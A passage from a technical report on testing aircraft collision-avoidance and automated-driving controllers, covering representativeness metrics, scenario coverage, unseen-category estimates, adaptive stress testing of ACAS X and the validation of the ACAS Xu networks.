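The two ratings probably disagree because of a calculation error. The TVD can never exceed half of V, so a V of 0.168 would mean that moving at most 8.4% of the data could produce the target. That is impossible if most of the data lie within 500 feet and the target is as broad as the paper describes. The calculation appears to have also divided by the number of bins minus one under the square root. The paper does not correct for this, but undoing the division gives a V of about 1.7 for altitude, above the team's failure threshold of 0.4.

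The data also include the climbs and descents the controller commanded. A new version of the controller would manoeuvre differently and so change the measured representativeness, even on identical encounters. Testers can avoid this by comparing the encounters as they would unfold without avoidance manoeuvres. The Lincoln models also describe encounters this way.

### Comparing generated scenarios with recorded driving

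The TVD ignores how far apart two categories are. If every car in a test follows the car ahead at 20.1 metres, every car on the road follows at 20.0 metres, and a bin boundary lies between those values, the TVD is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 metres, because it measures how far the probability has to move. It is also called the earth mover's distance because, if each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other.

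In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) propose a metric based on this distance. They wanted to know whether artificial driving scenarios resemble real ones without merely copying them. Their data came from 63 hours of driving, mostly on motorways, in which 20 people drove the same car along a prescribed route. The recordings contained 289 cut-ins and 1,150 scenarios in which the car ahead braked.

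For braking, the team described each scenario by 53 numbers: the acceleration of the car ahead at 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap. It compressed these to four numbers that preserved 90% of the variation, fitted a smooth distribution to them, and drew 10,000 new scenarios. It used 80% of the recordings for fitting and held out the rest for the comparison. The metric is

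M = W(held-out, generated) + β · [W(held-out, generated) − W(fitting, generated)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance, β is 0.25 and lower scores are better. The term in brackets penalises copying, because copied scenarios lie closer to the fitting data than to the held-out data.

Replaying the recordings used for fitting scored 0.97, and the generated scenarios scored 0.84. Older methods that force the speed into a fixed curve did worse, scoring between 2.31 and 4.76. They also did worse for cut-ins, at about 1.7 compared with 1.3.

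De Gelder and colleagues then tested the metric. They treated their fitted distribution as the truth, so they could draw as much data from it as they liked. Replaying the fitting data scored best on the Wasserstein distance to a small held-out set, but newly generated scenarios scored better on the distance to a set of 10,000 scenarios, and also on the metric with the penalty. For cut-ins, the penalty raised the metric's correlation with the large-sample distance from 0.82 to 0.99. This is good evidence for the penalty, though the simulated truth came from the same method that scored best on the metric. The researchers do not know why a β of about 0.25 works, and suggest that the best value may depend on the dataset.

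Generated scenarios can score well and still leave out the dangerous ones. De Gelder and colleagues warn that the method is unlikely to generate emergency braking or reckless cut-ins if the recordings contain none. The held-out data come from the same drives, so they cannot reveal the gap.

A small Wasserstein distance between the sampled and real encounters limits the error in the failure rate only if the chance of failure changes gradually from one encounter to another. If that chance changes by at most L per unit of distance between encounters, the failure rates for sampled and real encounters differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. Neural controllers can switch advisories abruptly, so L may be very large.

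### Comparing road tests with reference statistics

Recorded drives may themselves be unrepresentative of traffic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe two studies of this problem. Langner and colleagues (2023) define representativeness as a statistical distance between data from open-road tests and reference statistics for the ODD. Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein (2022) focus on how to make the comparison, and take their reference statistics from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases.

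Such sources are convenient because a tester does not need a complete record of all traffic. According to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), summary statistics or the distributions of individual attributes are often enough to assess representativeness. For a safety test, however, a sample can match the distribution of each attribute and still miss a combination of them. Suppose that 10% of real driving takes place in rain and 30% at night, independently, so that 3% takes place on rainy nights. A test fleet that drives in rain only by day can still match both totals exactly. The TVD is then zero for weather and for time of day separately, but 0.06 for the two together.

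### The Warwick example

Reference data are also limited, so the real shares are uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for this by estimating the TOD with Bayesian statistics and reporting the distance as an interval.

The numerical example has five factors with two values each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour or above it. This gives 32 categories. The test suite has 1,600 synthetic scenarios and oversamples difficult conditions by design. Adverse weather, for instance, receives 1.4 times its normal weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

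For the TOD, the researchers start from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over all the possible sets of category shares. It has a mean, y, which is the best guess at the shares, and a strength, n₀, which is the number of observations that the guess is worth. After n field observations, of which c(k) fall into category k, the expected share of that category is

[n₀ · y(k) + c(k)] / (n₀ + n).

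The researchers vary the strength from 5 to 20 because they are unsure how much to trust the guess. Over that range, the TVD between the suite and the expected TOD runs from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and the JSD is at most 0.00004. They conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

But the example lists no field observations separate from the suite. If the suite's own 1,600 counts stood in for them, the estimated TOD would be a blend of the suite and the prior, and the TVD would equal

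n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) × (TVD between the suite and the prior mean).

The following check is not in the paper. The last column uses a TVD of 0.106 between the suite and the prior mean, recalculated from the probabilities and multipliers printed in the paper.

| Prior strength n₀ | Published TVD | Formula with 0.366, chosen to fit | Formula with 0.106, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
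| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0013 |

The published distances rise with n₀ as the formula predicts, except at a strength of 15. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say the distances rise because a stronger prior shifts the estimate away from the suite. This strongly suggests that the counts came from the suite. The distances are about 3.5 times larger than the printed tables imply, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

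In either case, the small distances give little information about operation. With 1,600 counts and a strength of at most 20, the prior has no more than about 1.2% of the weight, so the calculation mostly compares the suite with itself. The prior mean is the only separate description of operation in the example, and the suite's distance from it is about 0.1. Adverse weather alone makes up 38% of the suite and 30% of the prior mean, so the TVD between them must be at least 0.08.

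Real field data would not have produced such small distances either. Even if 1,600 field observations came from the same distribution as the suite, they would differ from it by about 0.05 on average by chance. Reducing that average to 0.0045 would take roughly 226,000 independent observations. The published interval leaves out this sampling error because it uses only the expected shares and varies only the strength of the prior.

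These problems affect the example more than the method, which could be useful with separate field data and a range of prior guesses. The researchers acknowledge that a suite and its reference often come from the same limited dataset, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases, but they leave that problem to future work. ISO/PAS 8800 lists the independence of datasets as a separate property, which Abbaspour and colleagues explain as preventing information from leaking between datasets through shared sources or collection methods.

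### What a small distance permits

Suppose a tester did establish a TVD of 0.0045 from independent data. The difference between the failure rates in operation and in the test is

Σ [p(e) − q(e)] · h(e),

where h(e) is the chance that encounter e ends in an NMAC. This difference is largest if every encounter that is more common in operation than in the test ends in an NMAC, and no other encounter does. It then equals the TVD. The failure rates can therefore differ by up to d, but no more.

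With a d of 0.0045, a controller that fails in 10⁻⁵ of test encounters could fail in up to 0.00451 of operational ones, about 450 times as often. Claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in operation would require a TVD well below 10⁻⁵. With the 32 Warwick categories, reducing the chance distance even to 10⁻⁵ would take about 46 billion field observations. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 failure-free encounters in service would support the same claim directly.

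The real difference is usually smaller than d. In Wiesbrock's example, the first tester's photographs have a TVD of 0.33 from the German mix, but the measured accuracy is wrong by only 3.3 percentage points, because the network's accuracy differs by only 10 points between cats and dogs and the error can be no larger than d times that gap. A tester who knew that no encounter has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an NMAC could reduce the bound in the same way, from 0.0045 to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. But a controller may fail every time in some encounters, and then the tester can't reduce the bound this way.

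### A bound on the ratio

A bound on the ratio of the probabilities is much more useful for rare failures. Suppose that no encounter is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, so that p(e) ≤ c · q(e) for every e. Then

Σ p(e) · h(e) ≤ c · Σ q(e) · h(e),

and the operational risk is at most c times the test risk. With a c of 3, a test result of 10⁻⁵ limits the operational rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵, apart from sampling error. For a weighted test, the encounter model takes the place of q. The inequality only needs to hold for encounters in which the controller can fail, but testers rarely know which ones those are.

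The two bounds can differ greatly on the same data. The largest ratio of a category's share under the prior mean to its share in the Warwick suite is about 1.5, for fast daytime driving on a clear highway in light traffic. If these category shares were the only difference between the suite and operation, the operational risk could be at most about 1.5 times the test risk. The TVD of 0.106 would allow the operational failure rate to be up to 10.6 percentage points higher than the test failure rate. Oversampling difficult conditions raises the ratio bound only a little, because it only slightly reduces the share of ordinary driving.

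A mismatch between known category shares is also the easiest kind to correct, since the tester can weight each category by its share in operation. This weighting does not correct differences inside the categories. Suppose that fast, nearly head-on encounters make up 10% of both the test and operation. The intruder turns towards the ownship at the last moment in 1 in 1,000 of these encounters in operation, but in only 1 in 100,000 in the test. If the controller fails in half of the encounters with late turns, they contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate in operation and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the test. The TVD between the category shares is zero, even though late turns in these encounters are 100 times as common in operation as in the test.

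The Lincoln Laboratory model's closest bin for horizontal miss distance, for example, extends past the 500-foot NMAC limit. The same share of generated and recorded encounters could fall in that bin whether the recorded ones were mostly inside the limit or mostly just outside it.

Merging encounters into categories can reduce the TVD and the largest ratio but never increases them. The values calculated from the true category shares are therefore lower limits on the values for individual encounters, but a safety claim needs an upper limit.

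Even the ratio for a whole category is uncertain if the category is rare. If a category never occurs in 1,600 field observations, its true share could still be up to 0.19% by the 3/n rule. A test set that gives it a share of 0.01% could be undersampling it by a factor of 19. Finer categories would expose more of the hidden differences but leave fewer observations in each category. Twenty factors with two values each produce about a million categories, and 1,600 observations would leave more than 99.8% of them empty.

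## Coverage and the search for failures

It is difficult to match how often each kind of situation occurs in operation, so testers often require only that the test set contain every kind at least once. Many also run a directed search for encounters in which the controller fails. Neither method produces a failure probability, but both can reveal problems that a random sample would miss.

### Counting kinds of situation

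Coverage is the share of defined kinds of situation that a test set contains at least once. For a single property, *WM-Cov* (2026) divides the number of values in the set by the number of possible values. A set with sunshine and rain but no snow or fog covers two of four weather types, or 50%. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) applies the same ratio to complete scenarios, using a tree of features to define the possible classes. It also counts how often each class occurs, which the ratio leaves out.

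Failures often need several conditions at once, so testers count combinations too. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) asks for every possible combination of values for any two or three of the influential factors. A list of tests that achieves this is a covering array. These six invented encounters cover every pair of values for five factors with two values each:

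| Intruder speed | Vertical motion | Path | Geometry | Pilot response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | level | straight | crossing | prompt |
| fast | level | straight | head-on | late |
| fast | climbing | straight | crossing | late |
| fast | climbing | turning | crossing | prompt |
| slow | climbing | turning | head-on | prompt |
| slow | level | turning | head-on | late |

The coverage depends on what the tester counts:

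| | Possible | In the six encounters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 80 | 55 | 69% |
| Complete combinations | 32 | 6 | 19% |

One of the missing triples is a fast, climbing intruder that approaches head-on. A controller that fails only against such intruders would pass all six tests.

The savings grow with the number of factors. Twenty factors with two values each have about a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests cover all 760 pairs of values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes combinatorial testing as a way to use fewer test cases while still detecting faults. This works if most faults depend on only a few factors. In the survey's procedure, testers then draw exact values from within each range, often using real-world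 distributions.

*WM-Cov* combines the coverage of single values and of pairs into one weighted score. The tester chooses the weights, so the same set can get different scores. With equal weights, a set that covers every single value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%. If pairs carry three-quarters of the weight, it scores 70%.

### Graphs of traffic and automatic labels

A fixed list of factors is awkward for road traffic because the number of vehicles varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore represented each traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the edges show whether one road user is following another, beside it or travelling in the opposite direction. They defined 18 small graphs for typical situations, such as a cut-in, and used a program to search for them within the larger scene graphs.

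One study compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from automated test cars in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. One pattern, in which a car leaves its lane at an intersection, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. The simulated share is only about six scenes, but that is enough for the pattern to count as covered in both datasets. Simple following was more common in the simulator, appearing in 42.3% of simulated scenes and 31.8% of recorded ones.

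Even where both datasets contained a pattern, the speeds differed. For a car ahead with another vehicle beside it, the simulator produced very few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 metres per second, a range that was common in the recordings. Coverage of patterns would not show this gap. The list of 18 patterns was also incomplete, accounting for only 62% of the road users. As an alternative, the researchers trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes receive similar numbers. A tester can then look for regions with many recorded scenes and no simulated ones, but must still decide how close two scenes have to be for one to cover the other.

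Large fleets record too many scenes for people to label. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) labels 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated cars for 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes, and the researchers treated its output as human labels. They used 8,000 of these scenes to train a model that reads images and text, and that model labelled the other 80,000. They then trained a smaller network to reproduce the labels from data that the car's software already computes. This network takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

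On 2,000 held-out scenes, the small network's precision averaged 82%, so roughly one in five of the conflicts it reported was not in the reference labels. It found 79% of the conflicts that were in those labels. False reports can badly distort coverage, because a single one makes a type of conflict that the fleet has never met count as covered. A network that wrongly reports a given type of conflict in one scene in 10,000 would do so about nine times in 90,000 scenes.

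If the labels are correct, the larger a random sample is, the rarer any category missing from it is likely to be. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. A dataset needs about 30,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of including one particular category that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenes. It needs about 72,000 to have the same chance of including all of 68 such categories.

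### Full coverage with very different failure rates

Consider again the invented drone whose encounters are 90% level, 9.9% climbing and 0.1% slow overtaking. Suppose its controller fails in 0.1% of the level encounters, 1% of the climbing ones and 20% of the overtaking ones. Three sets of 10,000 encounters all contain every category:

| Level | Climbing | Overtaking | Coverage | Expected failure rate in the set |
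|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 100% | 0.21% |
| 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 100% | 7.0% |
| 9,998 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10% |

The first set has the same mix of categories as operation, so 0.21% is the true rate. The second set's rate is about 34 times too high, but the tester can correct it by weighting each category by its share in operation. Weighting cannot correct the third set's rate, because the set has only one overtaking encounter. That encounter has an 80% chance of ending safely, in which case the test would record no failures in the most dangerous category.

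### The premise behind one test per category

A single test can show how the controller performs across a whole category only if the controller passes everywhere in that category or fails everywhere in it. Conventional software testing makes a similar assumption, called the uniformity hypothesis. Testers divide the inputs until any two tests in the same category are equally good at detecting a given error.

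Wiesbrock adapts the hypothesis to machine learning by asking testers to refine the categories until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. This is a weaker assumption than that every case in a category has the same outcome. If the controller fails in 1 in 1,000 cases throughout a category, the tester can pick any cases but needs many of them. One test would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, and the tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

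Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly achieve such a refinement systematically, and recommends making the categories as fine as possible. Abrupt changes in a neural controller's advisories make the refinement especially difficult, because the boundaries of the controller's failures may not match those of any category an engineer would think of, such as "fast" or "climbing".

Testers can partly check the premise by running several different encounters in each category. If some pass and others fail, testers need to split the category or run many more tests in it. If all pass, the evidence is weaker, because after ten random encounters without a failure, the category's failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

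Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the network, for example by counting the neurons that activate during testing. Wiesbrock considers such measures useful for finding systematic errors but not sufficient to show that the network works well enough in its intended domain. A test set could activate every neuron and still contain no slow overtaking encounters.

### Estimating what the sample has not seen

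Coverage divides by a list of known categories, but some situations may be missing from the list. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the categories seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of all the categories not yet seen. If a random sample of n encounters has f₁ categories with a single example each, the estimate is

probability that the next encounter belongs to an unseen category ≈ f₁/n.

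To see why, we can remove each of the n encounters from the sample in turn and treat it as the next to arrive. Its category would be new only if no other encounter in the sample shared it, which is true for f₁ of the n encounters. If 24 categories each appear once among 1,600 recorded encounters, about 1.5% of future encounters should belong to categories that the recordings do not contain.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into the part from well-represented situations and the part from the rest. The same split works for risk:

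R = (1 − B) × (failure rate in seen categories) + B × (failure rate in unseen categories),

where B is the probability of an unseen category. With B at 1.5%, a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 in the unseen categories would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would already be false, however well the controller handled everything else.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the situations. Pal and colleagues showed this with data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking. One dataset had 1,533 short recordings of 14 activities. Dividing the activities by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 observed categories, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer categories, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions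 and take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general. But a fine enough classification can produce a high figure in any dataset, since the Good-Turing estimate ranges from zero when all recordings share one category to 100% when each has its own.

Pal and colleagues also treated each category's share of the sample as its true probability in their calculations. This gives unseen categories a probability of zero, which is the error the Good-Turing estimate is meant to correct. Their figures are therefore more useful as an illustration of the effect of finer categories than as a test of the estimate.

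Good-Turing also requires independent, random draws from operation. If a set oversamples dangerous encounters, the method estimates the chance that the next draw from the same oversampling will be something new, rather than the chance in operation. Repeated observations of one situation also distort the estimate. In the 1,533 recordings, each five-second window overlapped the next by half, so one unusual movement could easily appear twice and no longer count as a single example, which would make the estimate too low.

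If no category appears exactly once in the sample, the estimated probability of unseen situations is zero, but this does not rule them out. If 1,000 rare categories each have a probability of one in a million, they make up 0.1% of encounters together, yet a sample of 1,600 has about a 20% chance of containing none of them. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. Even an accurate estimate does not identify the missing situations or show whether they are dangerous.

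### Adaptive stress testing

Stress testing looks directly for failures. In almost any realistic simulation, a tester can force a collision, for example by making the intruder dive at the ownship in the last second. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely path to an NMAC. They treat the simulator's random choices as an opponent's moves and use reinforcement learning to choose them.

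In their tests of ACAS X, the method works as follows.

1. The tester draws an encounter's starting positions and speeds and keeps them fixed.
2. At each simulated second, the search algorithm chooses a seed, a number that determines the next output of the random number generator. The seed decides how the pilots fly when no advisory restricts them.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft forward by one second. It returns the probability density of that random choice, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance.
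4. The algorithm receives a reward for the run and uses it to choose more promising seeds.
5. After a fixed number of runs, the algorithm returns the sequence with the highest reward, which anyone can replay.

The total reward for a run is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + (a large bonus if there is an NMAC, otherwise −d),

where xₜ is the random choice at time t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Subtracting the distance guides the search before it has found any NMAC. Once it has found one, the logarithms favour more likely paths, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A path that needs two events of probability 1 in 100 has a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The algorithm would prefer it to a path with six events of probability 1 in 10, which has a total of 1 in a million.

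The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. It scores each branch by its average reward plus a bonus if the branch has rarely been tried, so the search returns to promising paths but still explores others. The ACAS X prototype came as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not read or set, so they returned to an earlier point in an encounter by replaying the same seeds from the beginning. These prototypes used tables, but the method would work the same way on a neural network.

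### Near misses in the ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between two aircraft from 100 starting points drawn from the Lincoln Laboratory correlated model. Using 2,000 runs for each starting point, they found NMACs from 18 of them. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. They also searched from 100 starting points for three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew towards its centre, and found NMACs from 25 of them.

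The 18% is the share of chosen starting points from which an algorithm designed to cause an NMAC succeeded, so it is not a failure rate. The individual paths were extremely unlikely, and one had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the encounter model. Densities can rank paths of the same length, but they do not give the number of NMACs to expect in service.

The developers still learned from the failures how encounters go wrong. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot had responded. One pilot then climbed from below the other aircraft, and the reversal of the advisory came too late. In other cases, a pilot flew against the advisory during the five-second response delay, or an aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another. Lee and colleagues think these sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts,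 because real pilots receive a traffic alert beforehand and the simulation left out its effect.

A more troubling failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, directing one to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting instructions, and the system then instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate. They complied and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

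### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Differential stress testing looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators side by side, one for each system, with the same random seeds, so the random choices stay identical until the advisories make the simulations diverge. The algorithm receives a bonus for an NMAC in the first simulator and an equal penalty for an NMAC in the second.

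Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each search:

| | NMAC only with ACAS X | NMAC only with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting points that led to one | 10 | 22 |

They find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures specific to TCAS, because this agrees with random simulations in which ACAS X was safer. But several paths from one starting point may be variations of the same failure, so the starting points are a better basis for comparison. If both searches had been equally likely to succeed, a split of starting points at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Even a more uneven split would not show how often failures happen in traffic, because it measures how easily the algorithm finds them.

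Random simulation is better for comparing NMAC rates, while differential testing is better for finding the encounters in which the safer system does worse. Lee and colleagues cite official results from three encounter sets of 100,000 to 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS. In one encounter found by differential testing, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both aircraft early enough, but ACAS X alerted too late for the climbing aircraft to level off. ACAS X alerts later by design, to reduce unnecessary alerts, and this failure is a direct result. In an encounter that only TCAS failed, the pilots responded late to its reversals, which made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

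### Language models that write collisions

Testers of automated cars now also use language models to write scenarios. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two of them to find scenarios in which a car crashes in the CARLA simulator. A smaller model writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario has two cars besides the one under test, and for every ten-second segment the model gives each of them a target speed and one of eight positions around the tested car. The simulator runs the scenarios and reports the outcomes. When the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving, a more capable model uses the recent results to generate guidance for the smaller one on what to try.

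The researchers ran all methods on the same highway-oriented map at two speed settings. About 91% of their scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic algorithm and 64% for an earlier language-model method. The advice had no clear benefit. In the faster setting, 90.8% of the scenarios written with advice caused a collision, compared with 92.6% of those written without it. Scenarios with advice accounted for 77% of all collisions because they made up 78% of all scenarios. The comparison is somewhat biased against the advice because the system requested it only when progress had stalled.

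The method found about 404 distinct collision scenarios per run, counting two scenarios as distinct if one car has a different position or speed range in even one segment. By that definition there are about 10²¹ possible scenarios, so hundreds of distinct ones may share a single cause.

A collision also tells developers little if no driver could have prevented it. Ghazal and colleagues therefore label a collision avoidable if, at some sampled moment in the final two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is

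v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres,

where v is the car's speed and a is an assumed braking deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 60 miles per hour this is about 57 metres, and at 48 it is about 37. By this measure, 40% of the collisions were avoidable at the higher speed and 80% at the lower one. When the researchers tested a learned driving system at the higher speed, the figure was 84%.

The measure can count a collision as avoidable when it was not. If another car hits the tested car from the side, for example, the road ahead may be clear even though braking might not have prevented the impact. The calculation also leaves out reaction time. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as only weak evidence of a correctable fault. A stronger check would compute whether any physically possible manoeuvre could have avoided the collision, but they leave this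 for future work.

Unlike adaptive stress testing, this method does not model how likely the other drivers' behaviour is. The collision rate of 91% measures how well the language models create difficult traffic, and the method has no importance weights to convert it into a rate for ordinary traffic.

### What a search result proves

A single replayable failure disproves the claim that the controller never fails in the simulated conditions, regardless of how many tests passed. It doesn't disprove a claim about rates, such as no more than one NMAC in a million encounters, unless the tester can show that failures of this kind are common enough to exceed the claimed rate. Whether the failure matters for real aircraft also depends on how realistic the simulation is. Lee and colleagues question one of their own examples because it is unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

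An unsuccessful search proves much less. For the 82 two-aircraft starting points that produced no NMAC, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no NMAC was possible or the algorithm had missed one. If 2,000 independent random runs from one starting point had produced no NMAC, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of 0.15% on the NMAC probability there. The rule doesn't apply to 2,000 runs of the search, because the algorithm chose later runs based on earlier ones. An algorithm that favours small miss distances may also miss failures in which the aircraft move apart before turning back towards each other, because it may abandon those paths early.

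The search can also find only failures that its random choices can produce. In these experiments, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always followed advisories after a fixed delay, so more computing time would never have revealed an NMAC caused by a noisy measurement or a pilot who ignored an advisory.

### Using the results to correct a sampled set

An empty category may indicate a gap in the encounter model or the test distribution. If the model cannot produce slow overtaking at all, the tester must change the model and estimate from traffic data how common such encounters are. If the model can produce them but the sample contains too few, the tester can draw more and give each one less weight, which improves coverage without distorting the failure rate.

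Failures found by a search need the same care, because adding them to a random sample inflates the apparent failure rate. If a random set of 10,000 encounters contains 2 NMACs, the rate is 0.02%. Adding 18 failures from a search would raise the apparent rate to 0.2%, although neither the controller nor the traffic has changed. The tester should instead identify the mechanism behind the failures, such as aircraft crossing in altitude before the pilot responds, and build a test distribution that produces many safe and unsafe encounters of that kind. The tester can then use importance weights to estimate the mechanism's contribution to the overall risk.

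If the encounter model produces these crossings once in 50,000 encounters and half of the crossings end in an NMAC, they add 10⁻⁵ to the NMAC rate. The original sample of 10,000 encounters had about an 18% chance of including at least one such crossing.

A search may also expose mistakes in the model. If it keeps finding NMACs that depend on manoeuvres pilots almost never fly, the model probably makes those manoeuvres too likely, and the estimated risk is too high. After correcting the probabilities, the tester can reweight the existing runs. If the developers change the controller instead, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. They can also keep the failed encounters as a separate, unweighted set to check that the old failures do not return.

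## Collisions that random sampling missed in the ACAS Xu networks

In 2016 and 2018, the developers of the ACAS Xu networks simulated millions of random encounters, and the best networks did about as well as the table they replaced, or better. In 2022, Bak and Tran searched closely related networks systematically and usually found a collision within a minute. Some of these collisions would not have happened without the avoidance system.

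### The simulations of 2016 and 2018

The first network was a single large one. In 2016, Julian and colleagues simulated both it and the table, with sensor noise, in more than 1.5 million encounters drawn from an encounter model. They weighted each encounter by its relative probability. They measured how often an encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), how often the system issued an alert, and how often it reversed the direction of its advice.

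| | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters | 1.546 | 1.272 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network had 18% fewer NMACs than the table, even though it was trained only on the table. Julian and colleagues think the difference arises between the table's grid points, where the network's scores change smoothly and it sometimes alerts a little earlier. They warned that the encounter set concentrates on near misses and that the lower alert rate might not hold for a broader set.

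At these rates, an unweighted sample of 1.5 million encounters would contain about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. That gap is about two standard errors if the two systems are tested on separate samples, and more if they are tested on the same encounters. So the improvement is probably real for this encounter model, although the weights could make the estimate less precise.

For the 2018 study, Julian and colleagues changed the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system declares that a conflict has ended and then has to alert again. They simulated the changed table and the 45 smaller networks in 10 million encounters.

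| Controller | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After the first correction | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After the second correction | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table, and the researchers traced the problem to the training data. When an alert is active and the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table heavily penalises "clear of conflict". This penalty stops abruptly at the edge of the region where it applies. A network's output is continuous, so it fits such a jump badly and becomes less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty before training and added it back afterwards with a formula.

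The second correction concerned adjustments that the ACAS Xu software makes to the scores in flight, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. Training had widened the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions, so these adjustments often failed to change the network's advice. The researchers retrained the networks using the best action after the adjustments as the correct answer.

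The final networks had 1.4% fewer NMACs than the table. In plain samples of 10 million encounters, that would be 1,451 NMACs compared with 1,472. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two separate samples by about 54. The results suggest that the networks are about as safe as the table, but not that they are safer.

### How the backward search works

Neither study separated NMACs caused by bad advice from those caused by noisy sensors or a manoeuvring intruder. Bak and Tran ruled out these other causes by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. A safe system should at least avoid collisions under those conditions.

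Bak and Tran examined the 45 networks that researchers use as a verification benchmark, which have 50 neurons per layer. The networks in the 2018 study were closely related but had 45 neurons per layer. Bak and Tran also took each advisory directly from the network's scores, without the adjustments that the ACAS Xu software makes in flight.

Their method starts from the NMACs, because these occupy a tiny part of the state space, and works backwards in steps of one second.

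1. Place the intruder at the centre of a map, flying east, at the moment of the NMAC. The ownship is then somewhere within 500 feet. This loses no generality, because the advisories depend only on relative positions and headings.
2. Divide all such situations into cells. The first search used 4 cells for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion. Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 cells.
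3. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The ownship turns at a constant rate during that second, so the equations of motion can run in reverse.
4. Divide those earlier states into cells of the same kind and run the network at the centre of each. Keep only the cells in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the NMAC.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no cells remain, nothing leads to that NMAC. If a path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the limit of the system's range, it connects an ordinary starting position to an NMAC.
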